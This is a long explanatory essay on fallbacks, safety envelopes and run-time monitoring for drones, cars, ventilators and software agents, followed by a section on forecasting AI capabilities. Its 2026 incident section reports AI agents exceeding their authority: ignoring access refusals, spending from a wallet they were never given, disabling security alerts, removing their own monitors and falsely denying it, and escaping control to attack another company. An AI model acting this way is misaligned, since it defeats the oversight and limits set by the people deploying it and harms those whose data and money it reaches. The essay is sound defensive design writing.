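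Suppose a hospital uses a learned controller to adjust a ventilator to each patient's breathing. If the controller's monitor detects a problem, switching the ventilator off would kill a patient who can't breathe unaided. A better fallback is to switch to a fixed breathing rate and pressure that a clinician chose beforehand, and to sound a loud alarm for the staff. These settings may be uncomfortable and suit the patient less well than the controller's, but they keep the patient alive until someone arrives. If the ventilator loses power altogether, a nurse needs a hand-operated resuscitator within reach.

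Even an aircraft on the ground can't always stop safely, because another may be about to land on the same runway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system from the aerospace company Collins that accounts for this. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using camera images. Separate monitors estimate it from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relies on whichever has the smallest error at the time. It can then command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop.

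The "slow" command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The researchers tested the design with a network they had deliberately trained badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

A fallback can do harm if the system has misunderstood the situation. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, which is presumably why the designers chose it.

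### What the UN rules and IEEE 7009 require

Governments have begun to write fallbacks into vehicle law. The UN's draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that a fallback must reach. The United Nations (2026) gave notice in July that the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

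*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the UN rules for automated driving divide automated features into those that need a "fallback user", who must take over when asked, and those that don't. Before handing over control, the system must check that the user is ready. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

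Under an older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, if the driver doesn't respond to a handover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself, and then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, the car covers 167 m during the wait and another 35 m while braking. At 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows, the total is about 520 m. To finish this sequence before leaving its operational design domain (ODD), a car at that speed has to recognise the boundary about half a kilometre ahead.

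The draft rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state should be. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance on this in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible end states include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

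This flexibility makes sense, since a car with a failing steering motor may have no better choice than to stop in its own lane. But it leaves a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the rules, notes that they don't define an unsafe place to stop or require a report when a car stops in one. A car that stopped on a level crossing might never appear in the manufacturer's figures. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also rejects the idea that features without a fallback user can meet a lower standard. After leaving the ODD, features with and without a fallback user must aim to stop somewhere safe and follow the traffic rules.

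The working group was still debating these points in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council want a car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition when it has too little time for a safe handover. This proposal uses the same calculation as the drone, and it seems clearly right. The UK listed basic open questions, including how to define the condition and what should happen after the car reaches it.

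IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. Developers who follow it measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and improve one that does badly. For the drone, suitable evidence might be the share of staged failures that end in a stable hover, and how far the drone travelled each time. The standard is too broad to supply figures like the 30 m cordon, so designers still have to derive those from the hazards of their own systems.

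### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
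| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The software sees a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
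| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 110 m away, and at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s² it could have stopped in under 30 m. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

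Uber added the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the system was meant to verify the danger, and the driver could take over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car would brake hard. If not, it would only sound a warning and slow gently, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 m away. Full braking from there would have cut the impact speed by more than half if the brakes had taken effect immediately, and by less in practice.

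The car already had an independent fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. The NTSB reported that the two companies' radars might have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. The switch in F3269 is meant to choose which system has control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three.

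Without it, the only fallback was the driver, who had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Given the research on vigilance, Uber should have expected such lapses. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel couldn't have reacted to the warning in time, because it came 0.2 seconds before impact.

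### What the method needs

Run-time assurance needs three things that designers can't take for granted: a known safe state, a boundary that a monitor can check, and a fallback that works in the conditions that triggered it.

A state that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe when a whole fleet enters it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars were programmed to treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. Staff could handle occasional requests, but the power cut affected many cars at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from October 2026 raises the possibility of new UN requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

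Choosing between several safe states can also take too long. In 2024 Rohan Sinha, Marco Pavone and colleagues proposed a two-stage system for robots, including drones. A fast detector flags an unusual scene, and a slower language model decides whether the robot needs a fallback and which one. To allow for that delay, the route planner chooses only movements that keep every fallback within reach while the language model is working. The method still requires someone to list the possible fallbacks in advance, and software agents often have none as simple as a drone's hovering.

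Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. A monitor can easily check distance from a cordon, but one that had to decide whether a photograph contains a cable would need much the same abilities as the image model. Monitors are even harder to define for cars that use a single network for everything from camera images to steering, because there may be no intermediate results to inspect. A monitor can still check what the car does, but it may then have less time to act. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such single-network systems need their own requirements.

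Even when designers know what they want to avoid, it can be impractical to calculate the boundary beyond which a fallback can no longer succeed. Reachability analysis finds this boundary, but the standard method uses a grid that covers every variable. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million grid points and six give a trillion. Some researchers instead train neural networks to approximate the boundary, then test samples to estimate how often the approximation is wrong. This makes larger problems feasible, but safety then depends partly on a learned component.

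Another approach avoids mapping the whole boundary by constantly checking only the current situation. In 2020 Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues described a method in which a car carries out a manoeuvre only after checking that it could still reach a safe standstill afterwards, whatever other road users legally did. If the check fails, the car follows the last stopping plan that passed. The guarantee doesn't cover illegal behaviour by others, such as a driver running a red light.

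The conditions that trigger a fallback often weaken it too. A 14 m/s gust takes the drone outside its envelope and also makes it harder to hover. F3269 requires designers to provide both a monitor and a recovery function at every point where the complex function is meant to operate, or rule out operation there. Under a bridge deck, for example, the drone may lose its satellite position and be unable to hover in place. Its designers would have to add another way to hold position or forbid flights there. But a drone that has left its envelope may be in conditions they didn't check.

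The fallback therefore needs a wider envelope than the system it replaces. If the drone's wind limit is 10 m/s, its designers might build and test the hover function for 15 m/s, so it still works if the wind rises before the monitor triggers the switch. The margin should depend on how quickly conditions can change. In a gorge where the wind can double within seconds, even a 15 m/s limit may be too low.

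Several fallbacks can cover more conditions than one, but their monitors may give conflicting signals. The drone's battery monitor might signal for an immediate landing when people are directly below. F3269 requires the monitor to give the switch one unambiguous choice, but leaves the designers to set the priorities. In 2020 Mark Skoog, Loyd Hook and Wes Ryan drew on work at NASA to propose ranking such conflicts by risk. Nagarajan and colleagues still list arbitration between monitors as a problem needing more research. For the drone, the designers could at least decide in advance that it should glide towards the river if the battery is failing, and keep the river clear of boats during inspections.

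## Setting and enforcing limits for software agents

The drone's envelope mostly describes its surroundings, such as wind, light and distance from people. A software agent's surroundings are harder to describe because it may read hundreds of unchecked emails and web pages in an afternoon. But its designers can decide what it can access and change, so its envelope mainly defines its authority: which tools, data, money and people it may deal with, which actions it may take, for how long, and when it must ask for permission.

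Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. Its envelope might look like this:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tools | Look up an order, pay a refund, reply to the customer |
| Data | The order in question and the customer's messages about it |
| Money | $100 per refund, and never more than the customer paid |
| People | Only the customer who placed the order |
| Actions | Refund, decline or pass to staff |
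| Time | One refund a minute, with access that expires each week unless a manager renews it |
| When to ask | Any claim above $100, and any mention of injury or legal action |

Omissions from this table should work differently from omissions in the drone's. Leaving air temperature out of the drone's envelope implied that temperature didn't matter, but designers can limit an agent's authority to the actions its table lists. An agent with no tool for changing a customer's address can't change one by mistake, even if nobody anticipated that mistake.

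It is easy to overlook an agent's authority to make commitments, one of six dimensions on which *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures autonomy. The refund agent can't pay more than $100, but it can write to a customer promising to refund a $900 order, and the shop may have to honour the promise. To guard against this, its designers could have ordinary software write any sentence that mentions an amount.

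OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, covers many of the same topics. The September 2025 version requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for long tasks. The scope specifies the permitted sub-goals, acceptable side effects such as costs, access to tools and accounts, and when the model must pause for approval. It must also include a shutdown timer, so that work stops at a set time unless someone renews it.

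Government rules are still general. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to LatticeFlow, an AI evaluation company, the framework says organisations should assess each use before building the agent, including its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. They should also formally accept the remaining risk and require human approval at significant points. The framework also says that conventional software suits some jobs better. The shop, for example, doesn't need AI to refund an unopened parcel returned within 30 days.

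In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, with security, identity and interoperability as its priorities. Two months later, federal bank regulators excluded agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) finds no published standard for stating, in a form that others can test, what a deployed agent may do.

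### What a spending limit guarantees

Suppose a member of staff reviews the agent's refunds every hour. The most the shop can lose before anyone notices a problem is:

exposure = largest refund × refunds per minute × minutes between reviews

= $100 × 1 × 60 = $6,000

Reviewing every ten minutes would reduce this to $1,000, while leaving the agent unreviewed for 12 hours overnight would raise it to $72,000. Automatic monitoring can shorten the interval, but it doesn't recover the money. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions.

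With a daily cap of $2,000, an agent that starts paying every claim in full reaches the cap after 20 refunds, or 20 minutes, and the payment service refuses the rest. This limits the loss even if the shop doesn't know whether the model misread its instructions, accepted a fraudster's claim or changed after an update. The cap can be a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can test in the usual way.

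*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines inherent risk as the possible consequences of an agent's intended authority before counting any controls, and residual risk as what remains after counting the tested ones. Without the cap, the refund agent could pay out $100 × 1,440, or $144,000, in a day. The cap lowers the residual risk to $2,000 a day, but the inherent risk is still $144,000. The designers should therefore test the cap as carefully as a $144,000 risk deserves, because they rely on it completely.

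Several mistakes could make the cap much weaker than it looks:

- If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $2,000 just before and $2,000 just after, for a loss of $4,000 in 40 minutes. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this.
- If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own cap, the real limit is $20,000. All the copies need to draw on one total.
- If two copies request $100 at the same moment when the total is $1,900, the service may approve both and reach $2,100. It has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.
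- If the agent can issue gift cards through another tool, the cap on refunds doesn't cover them.

The cap also limits how fast the shop loses money more than how much it loses in total. A fault that goes unnoticed for a month could cost $60,000, so someone still needs to review refunds, though less urgently. Legitimate claims will sometimes exceed the cap, for example after a product recall. The agent then queues further claims for staff, which is slow but does little harm.

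Fraud is a good reason to prefer such a cap to an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. *R-BED* calculates expected harm from misuse as the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds against the controls, times the severity. The probability of an attempt can change because people respond to the system. Once a fraudster finds a story that works and posts it online, the shop can learn very little from last month's fraud rate, but the cap is still $2,000.

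It does not stop the agent from refusing valid claims. A shop that measured only its losses could end up with an agent that turns down almost everyone, so staff should also check a sample of refusals.

### Writing an agent's envelope formally

An informal table like the refund agent's leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a breach. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's envelope as five elements:

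E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company:

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | Actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious activity, file reports, escalate, but not approve loans or trade |
| Σ, domain | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
| Φ, safety properties | Conditions that must always hold | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them |
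| Γ, governance constraints | Regulations that limit its decisions | US financial reporting rules |
| Λ, autonomy level | How far it may act alone | Level 2 |

At level 0, the agent only makes suggestions. At level 1, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At level 2, it acts within its limits and escalates when its confidence is low. At level 3, it works alone and reports afterwards. Agents at higher levels must pass more tests, with a higher pass mark.

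A record of the agent's work complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and all the conditions in Φ and Γ hold. This definition leaves out Λ, so designers would be wise to also write the need for approval as a safety property. Otherwise, a level 0 agent could file a report without approval and still comply.

Checking one step at a time can also miss breaches of limits on totals. Thirty refunds of $100 each satisfy a $100 per-refund limit but break a $2,000 cap on the total, so each check must include the running total. One of Tuan and Sanyal's examples requires the agent to "eventually" file a report on any transaction above $10,000. No log can prove a breach of that rule, since the agent might still file later, but adding a deadline would fix this.

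Tuan and Sanyal tested how well AI-generated test scenarios covered the relevant regulations, not whether agents stay inside their envelopes. Using five combinations of industry and country, they checked the scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements when the model that wrote them had a structured description of the regulations, and 33.1% when it worked from a set of imagined users. Coverage with the structured description was not significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than with plain-text extracts from the same material or with only the agent's role and industry.

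The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents and ran the scenarios. Scenarios based on the structured description caught 40% of the faults, the lowest of the four methods, but the differences between methods were not significant. The proposed certificate requires tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, about twice what the best method achieved. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass rate required for approval. The study used an AI model as the judge, and Tuan founded the company whose platform it evaluates. The five elements are a good checklist, but the study is weak evidence that a certificate based on them would mean much.

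An agent can also make mistakes while staying within its authority. At a Vietnamese bank, a trial agent authorized to screen new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Limits on authority can reduce the damage from such errors, but designers still have to measure how often the errors happen.

### Recognising work outside the envelope

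Hsu and colleagues propose a standard profile for each agent that a financial company deploys. Its scope has five parts:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the operational design domain (ODD), A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent. A profile applies to one deployment, with its particular model, tools and passwords. The same product poses a much smaller risk in a test environment with read-only access than with access to live accounts.

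The 12 classes of action are ordered roughly from reversible to irreversible. Reading and analysing come first, then drafting, making internal changes and messaging outsiders, followed by moving money, making regulatory filings, changing access rights and creating further agents. By this measure alone, an agent that reads files by itself is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The ranking leaves out how sensitive the files are, so each profile records that separately.

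An agent's tier depends on what people actually do. At tier 2 a person approves every material action, while at tier 3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent from tier 2 to tier 3, regardless of its settings. Assessors would also compare the written policy with the agent's credentials. If the policy is "read-only" but the password allows changes, the agent's real authority includes making changes.

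The proposal's most demanding requirement is that an agent recognise when a request, resource or situation lies outside the domain for which the agent has been assessed. It should then halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls, which are demands that investors trading with borrowed money provide more collateral.

For example, suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $60 back on a heater and mentions that it burned her son. The amount is within every limit, so the payment service will approve it. But the shop may be selling a dangerous product, and if the agent only issues the refund, it would close the only message that revealed the danger.

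Suppose the agent gets 1,000 messages a week, of which 20 are outside its domain. If it recognises 90% of those and wrongly escalates 2% of the other 980, staff will receive 18 messages that they need to see and about 20 that they don't. Two will get through unrecognised. The harm from those two depends on the agent's other limits. With only its refund and reply tools, the agent might still do harm by delaying a safety warning. If it could also negotiate settlements, it might get the customer to sign away her claim.

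A technical standard could reasonably adopt this requirement, because assessors can test it with cases on both sides of the boundary. Designers should still assume that some cases will go unrecognized, because recognition depends on the same model whose mistakes they are trying to contain.

### Limits that change with conditions

How much authority an agent should have may change during a task. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms before three o'clock. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, such as leaving residents alone during rest periods. An operational layer then checks current conditions. It blocks the visit to one room, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the robot's speed limit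 in a dim corridor. A functional layer controls the robot's movements while it drives.

The operational layer also sets what they call an autonomy envelope:

E(w) = (L, Π, H)

Here w is the estimated state of the world, L is the autonomy level, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the robot may continue before a checkpoint. When conditions deteriorate, the layer may only reduce the robot's authority. Similarly, if the shop's fraud database went offline, the payment service could lower the refund agent's limit from $100 to $20 and require a person to check every tenth refund.

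Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes. If U, O and F stand for the three layers meeting their guarantees, the chance that all of them do is:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If each probability is 99%, the combined probability is about 97%. A robot with a 97% chance of completing each task safely would have only about a 5% chance of safely completing 100 tasks, if the outcomes were independent. Layers like these are more useful when limits on speed, force or money also keep each failure small.

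Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check can never be enough, because the relevant information becomes available at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the caregiver's instruction whether a corridor is dim. This is a convincing argument for checking at several stages, but a less convincing one for three separate components, since one component could run all the checks at the right times. Their position paper includes no experiment and lists estimating the probabilities from real, interdependent records as an open problem.

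### Controls inside and outside the model

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between a model's intrinsic properties (what it can do and tends to do) and extrinsic factors, such as where people deploy it and what they permit it to do. It argues that capability-based methods aren't yet mature enough for systematic governance, and that intervening on extrinsic factors is more practical today.

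The refund agent's $100 limit can be either kind of control. The shop could write "never refund more than $100" in the model's instructions, or set the payment service to reject larger amounts. As Dai and colleagues write, "prompts are not enforceable constraints". If 200 customers a day ask for more than $100 and the model follows its instruction 99.5% of the time, it will break the limit about once a day, and more often once customers learn which requests succeed. The payment service will reject every such refund unless its code is faulty.

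*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as mainly a way to detect and escalate problems, which doesn't reduce risk directly. It also calls techniques for steering a model's behaviour during use brittle, and finds that they have not yet provided meaningful assurance.

Intrinsic controls are still necessary, because a payment service can't check whether a customer's story is plausible or detect that a heater burned a child. If designers can write a limit as a number, a list or a permission, it makes sense to enforce it outside the model. They can train and instruct the model to handle the rest, and set the external limits on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

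Extrinsic controls can fail too. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A limit protects people only if the agent cannot change or get around it, and designers have to test that against the agent's actual abilities.

### What happened in 2026

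OpenAI began publishing reports on its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework in September 2026. By mid-October it had described 19 incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. The table includes two of these, two later cases in which agents interfered with monitoring, and a breach in Australia that Information Age reported in November:

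| Date | Limit exceeded | Discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June | A government website refused access, and an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data anyway | Published in October |
| 26 June | An agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | Discovered in September, published in October |
| June | An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | Australian government told in September |
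| 3 October | An agent switched off security alerts | Published after 17 days |
| 6 October | An agent removed its own monitor, then denied it | Published after 14 days |

Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable". After the hospital data case and others, OpenAI said it had strengthened its security controls, blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

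In the hospital case, the agent's written reasoning included repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but the agent continued. In the wallet case, the reasoning also included questions about whether the agent had permission, but the agent then treated the money as effectively abandoned. A model may therefore cross a limit that it can correctly identify, so designers shouldn't treat its ability to explain a rule as evidence that it will follow the rule.

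The wallet case also shows that a spending cap on the payment tool testers provide doesn't cover money an agent finds elsewhere. Designers can address this for the refund agent by letting it connect only to the order system, the payment service and the shop's mail server.

Both October cases arose from routine programming work. The agent that switched off the alerts was repairing a testing system and had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had tended to evade monitoring.

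The answer matters a great deal for training future models, but the designers of a particular system can act without it. Under either explanation, the agents could change the monitoring because they had permission to change the code. A monitor should run under an account that the agent can't use, and the agent's work should stop automatically if the monitor stops. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial, which is a good reason to rely on system logs instead of an agent's account of its own work.

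These cases can't show how often agents exceed their limits, because OpenAI chose what to publish and didn't say how many tasks its agents had completed. A company that looks harder for incidents or reports more of them will also appear to have more. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

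At least 67 days passed between the cryptocurrency payment and its discovery. If the shop took that long to notice a fault in its refund agent, it could lose about $9.6 million without the daily cap and $134,000 with it. Designers who base their limits on an hourly review should have evidence that the reviews will find a fault within an hour.

### Teams of agents

A group of agents can do something that no member could do alone, even when a job is divided among them to limit each one's authority. At a bank, for example, one agent might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues point out that assessors therefore have to test the whole chain. They also want a company that builds many agents on a shared platform to enforce, in software, a limit on what any of them can do, since one password template that grants too much access would affect every agent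 at once.

Agents in a team may also check less carefully. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams had a worse safety record, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

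Naming a safety lead takes little effort, so it is probably worth trying. But it could work only by influencing how the models behave, which makes it an intrinsic control, and the shop would still need the $2,000 cap.

### When the situation can't be specified

The refund agent's limits are easy to write because a shop's problems are fairly orderly. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt that the approach transfers easily to war. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken, including that testers can specify a system's inputs and behaviour in advance. Car designers can list weather, road types and speeds, but military commanders face incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive them.

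One reply is that designers can limit an agent's authority even if they can't list the situations it will meet. This works for the shop, which also faces fraudsters, because a $100 refund costs the shop $100 whatever story they invent.

An example from Richard and colleagues tests this reply. An agent proposes moving a military maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving a unit that is protecting the main force, which would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. Both proposals are the same type of action, "reassign a unit", but the first is routine and the second could be disastrous.

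A limit on the number of reassignments wouldn't help, because one is enough to do the damage. The designers could forbid the agent to move any unit that is protecting an attack, but the software would then have to identify those units and determine when the attack begins, so the designers would again have to specify the situation. They could instead require an officer to approve every move, but the agent's pace would determine how many proposals each officer had to review. Officers would have the least time for each proposal when the fighting was fastest, and they might start approving proposals out of habit.

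Read-only access isn't necessarily safe either. In another of the study's scenarios, an agent fills gaps in a picture of activity at sea by choosing which sources to consult. It gives no orders, but commanders see only what it chose to look for. Limits on authority also can't prevent the harm an agent causes by failing to act.

The reply therefore holds only for actions whose worst result is tolerable in every situation the agent might meet. Small payments usually qualify, and so do changes that someone can reverse before they cause harm. Richard and colleagues reach a similar position in their work on testing. They find that current evidence doesn't support broad claims about how such agents will behave. Narrower claims may be possible as methods mature, such as claims about a bounded mission or about rules that software checks before any high-consequence action.

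Even a narrow boundary can go out of date. If an allied country connects its own system to a shared network of agents, that system comes with different rules of engagement and a different chain of authorisation, and earlier tests no longer cover the whole network. The safest rule is to give a new connection no authority until someone has assessed it. Armed forces may find that too slow during a conflict, and may also want agents to make many decisions whose worst result would be intolerable. For those decisions, a permission system can't replace a commander who understands the situation and has time to refuse.

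## When a model proves more capable than forecast

Designers set an agent's limits for the abilities they expect it to have. Suppose the online shop's refund agent runs on a network where the only route to the payroll system is a software flaw that nobody has found. That is adequate protection against an agent that can't find or exploit such flaws. If the developer then swaps in a model that can, the refund limit and the daily cap stay the same, but the agent may now be able to reach the payroll system.

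A model may gain an ability its developer never intended. Large models learn from general text and code, and training that makes a model better at repairing programs can also make it better at breaking into them. Because safeguards take time to build, developers need some forecast, before training ends, of what a model will be able to do.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Developers usually train a series of small trial models first and fit a curve to the results. The loss, which measures a model's average error, tends to fall smoothly as the amount of computation C increases:

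L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here a and b set how quickly the loss falls, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting this curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

No one can tell from a loss figure what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It grouped the problems by difficulty and excluded the hardest, and its forecasts were close for most of the rest. Another task asked models to judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it had turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got every question right.

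Abilities can seem to appear suddenly because a long task compounds small errors. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the mistakes are independent:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |

Testers who gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that it couldn't do the task. With 10,000 attempts they would see about 50 successes, and could track the success rate as it rose in later models. They could also score each step of the task separately. Either method makes performance on a task more predictable, but only if somebody thought to test that task.

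### Forecasting from trends

Outsiders rarely have access to trial models, so they extend trends in the scores of finished ones. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a slope s. The method looks for the values that best reproduce the actual scores:

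score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one at 180 scores 95% and one at 190 scores 98%. The last two scores are so close that the index needs harder benchmarks to rank those two models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, a model doesn't have to take every test, and Anthropic uses a version of the index in its own safety evaluations.

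Progress has repeatedly outpaced these trends. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the time horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months. A one-hour horizon would grow to 3.3 hours in a year at the old rate and to nearly 11 hours at the new one.

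The error also depends on which ability is forecast. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began to rely on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress continued at the old rate on the fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

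Even the smooth curve for loss isn't enough to predict what will happen next year, because it assumes a given amount of computation and a given method, and developers keep increasing the computation and improving the method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.14, which would have taken more than six years at the old rate, takes less than eleven months at the new one.

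### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview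 completed one of these simulations, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for securing software offered up to $100 million in credits, so much of the rise may have come from people searching more. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecast of "hacking ability" would have been too coarse, because a model that finds flaws needs different safeguards from one that turns them into working attacks.

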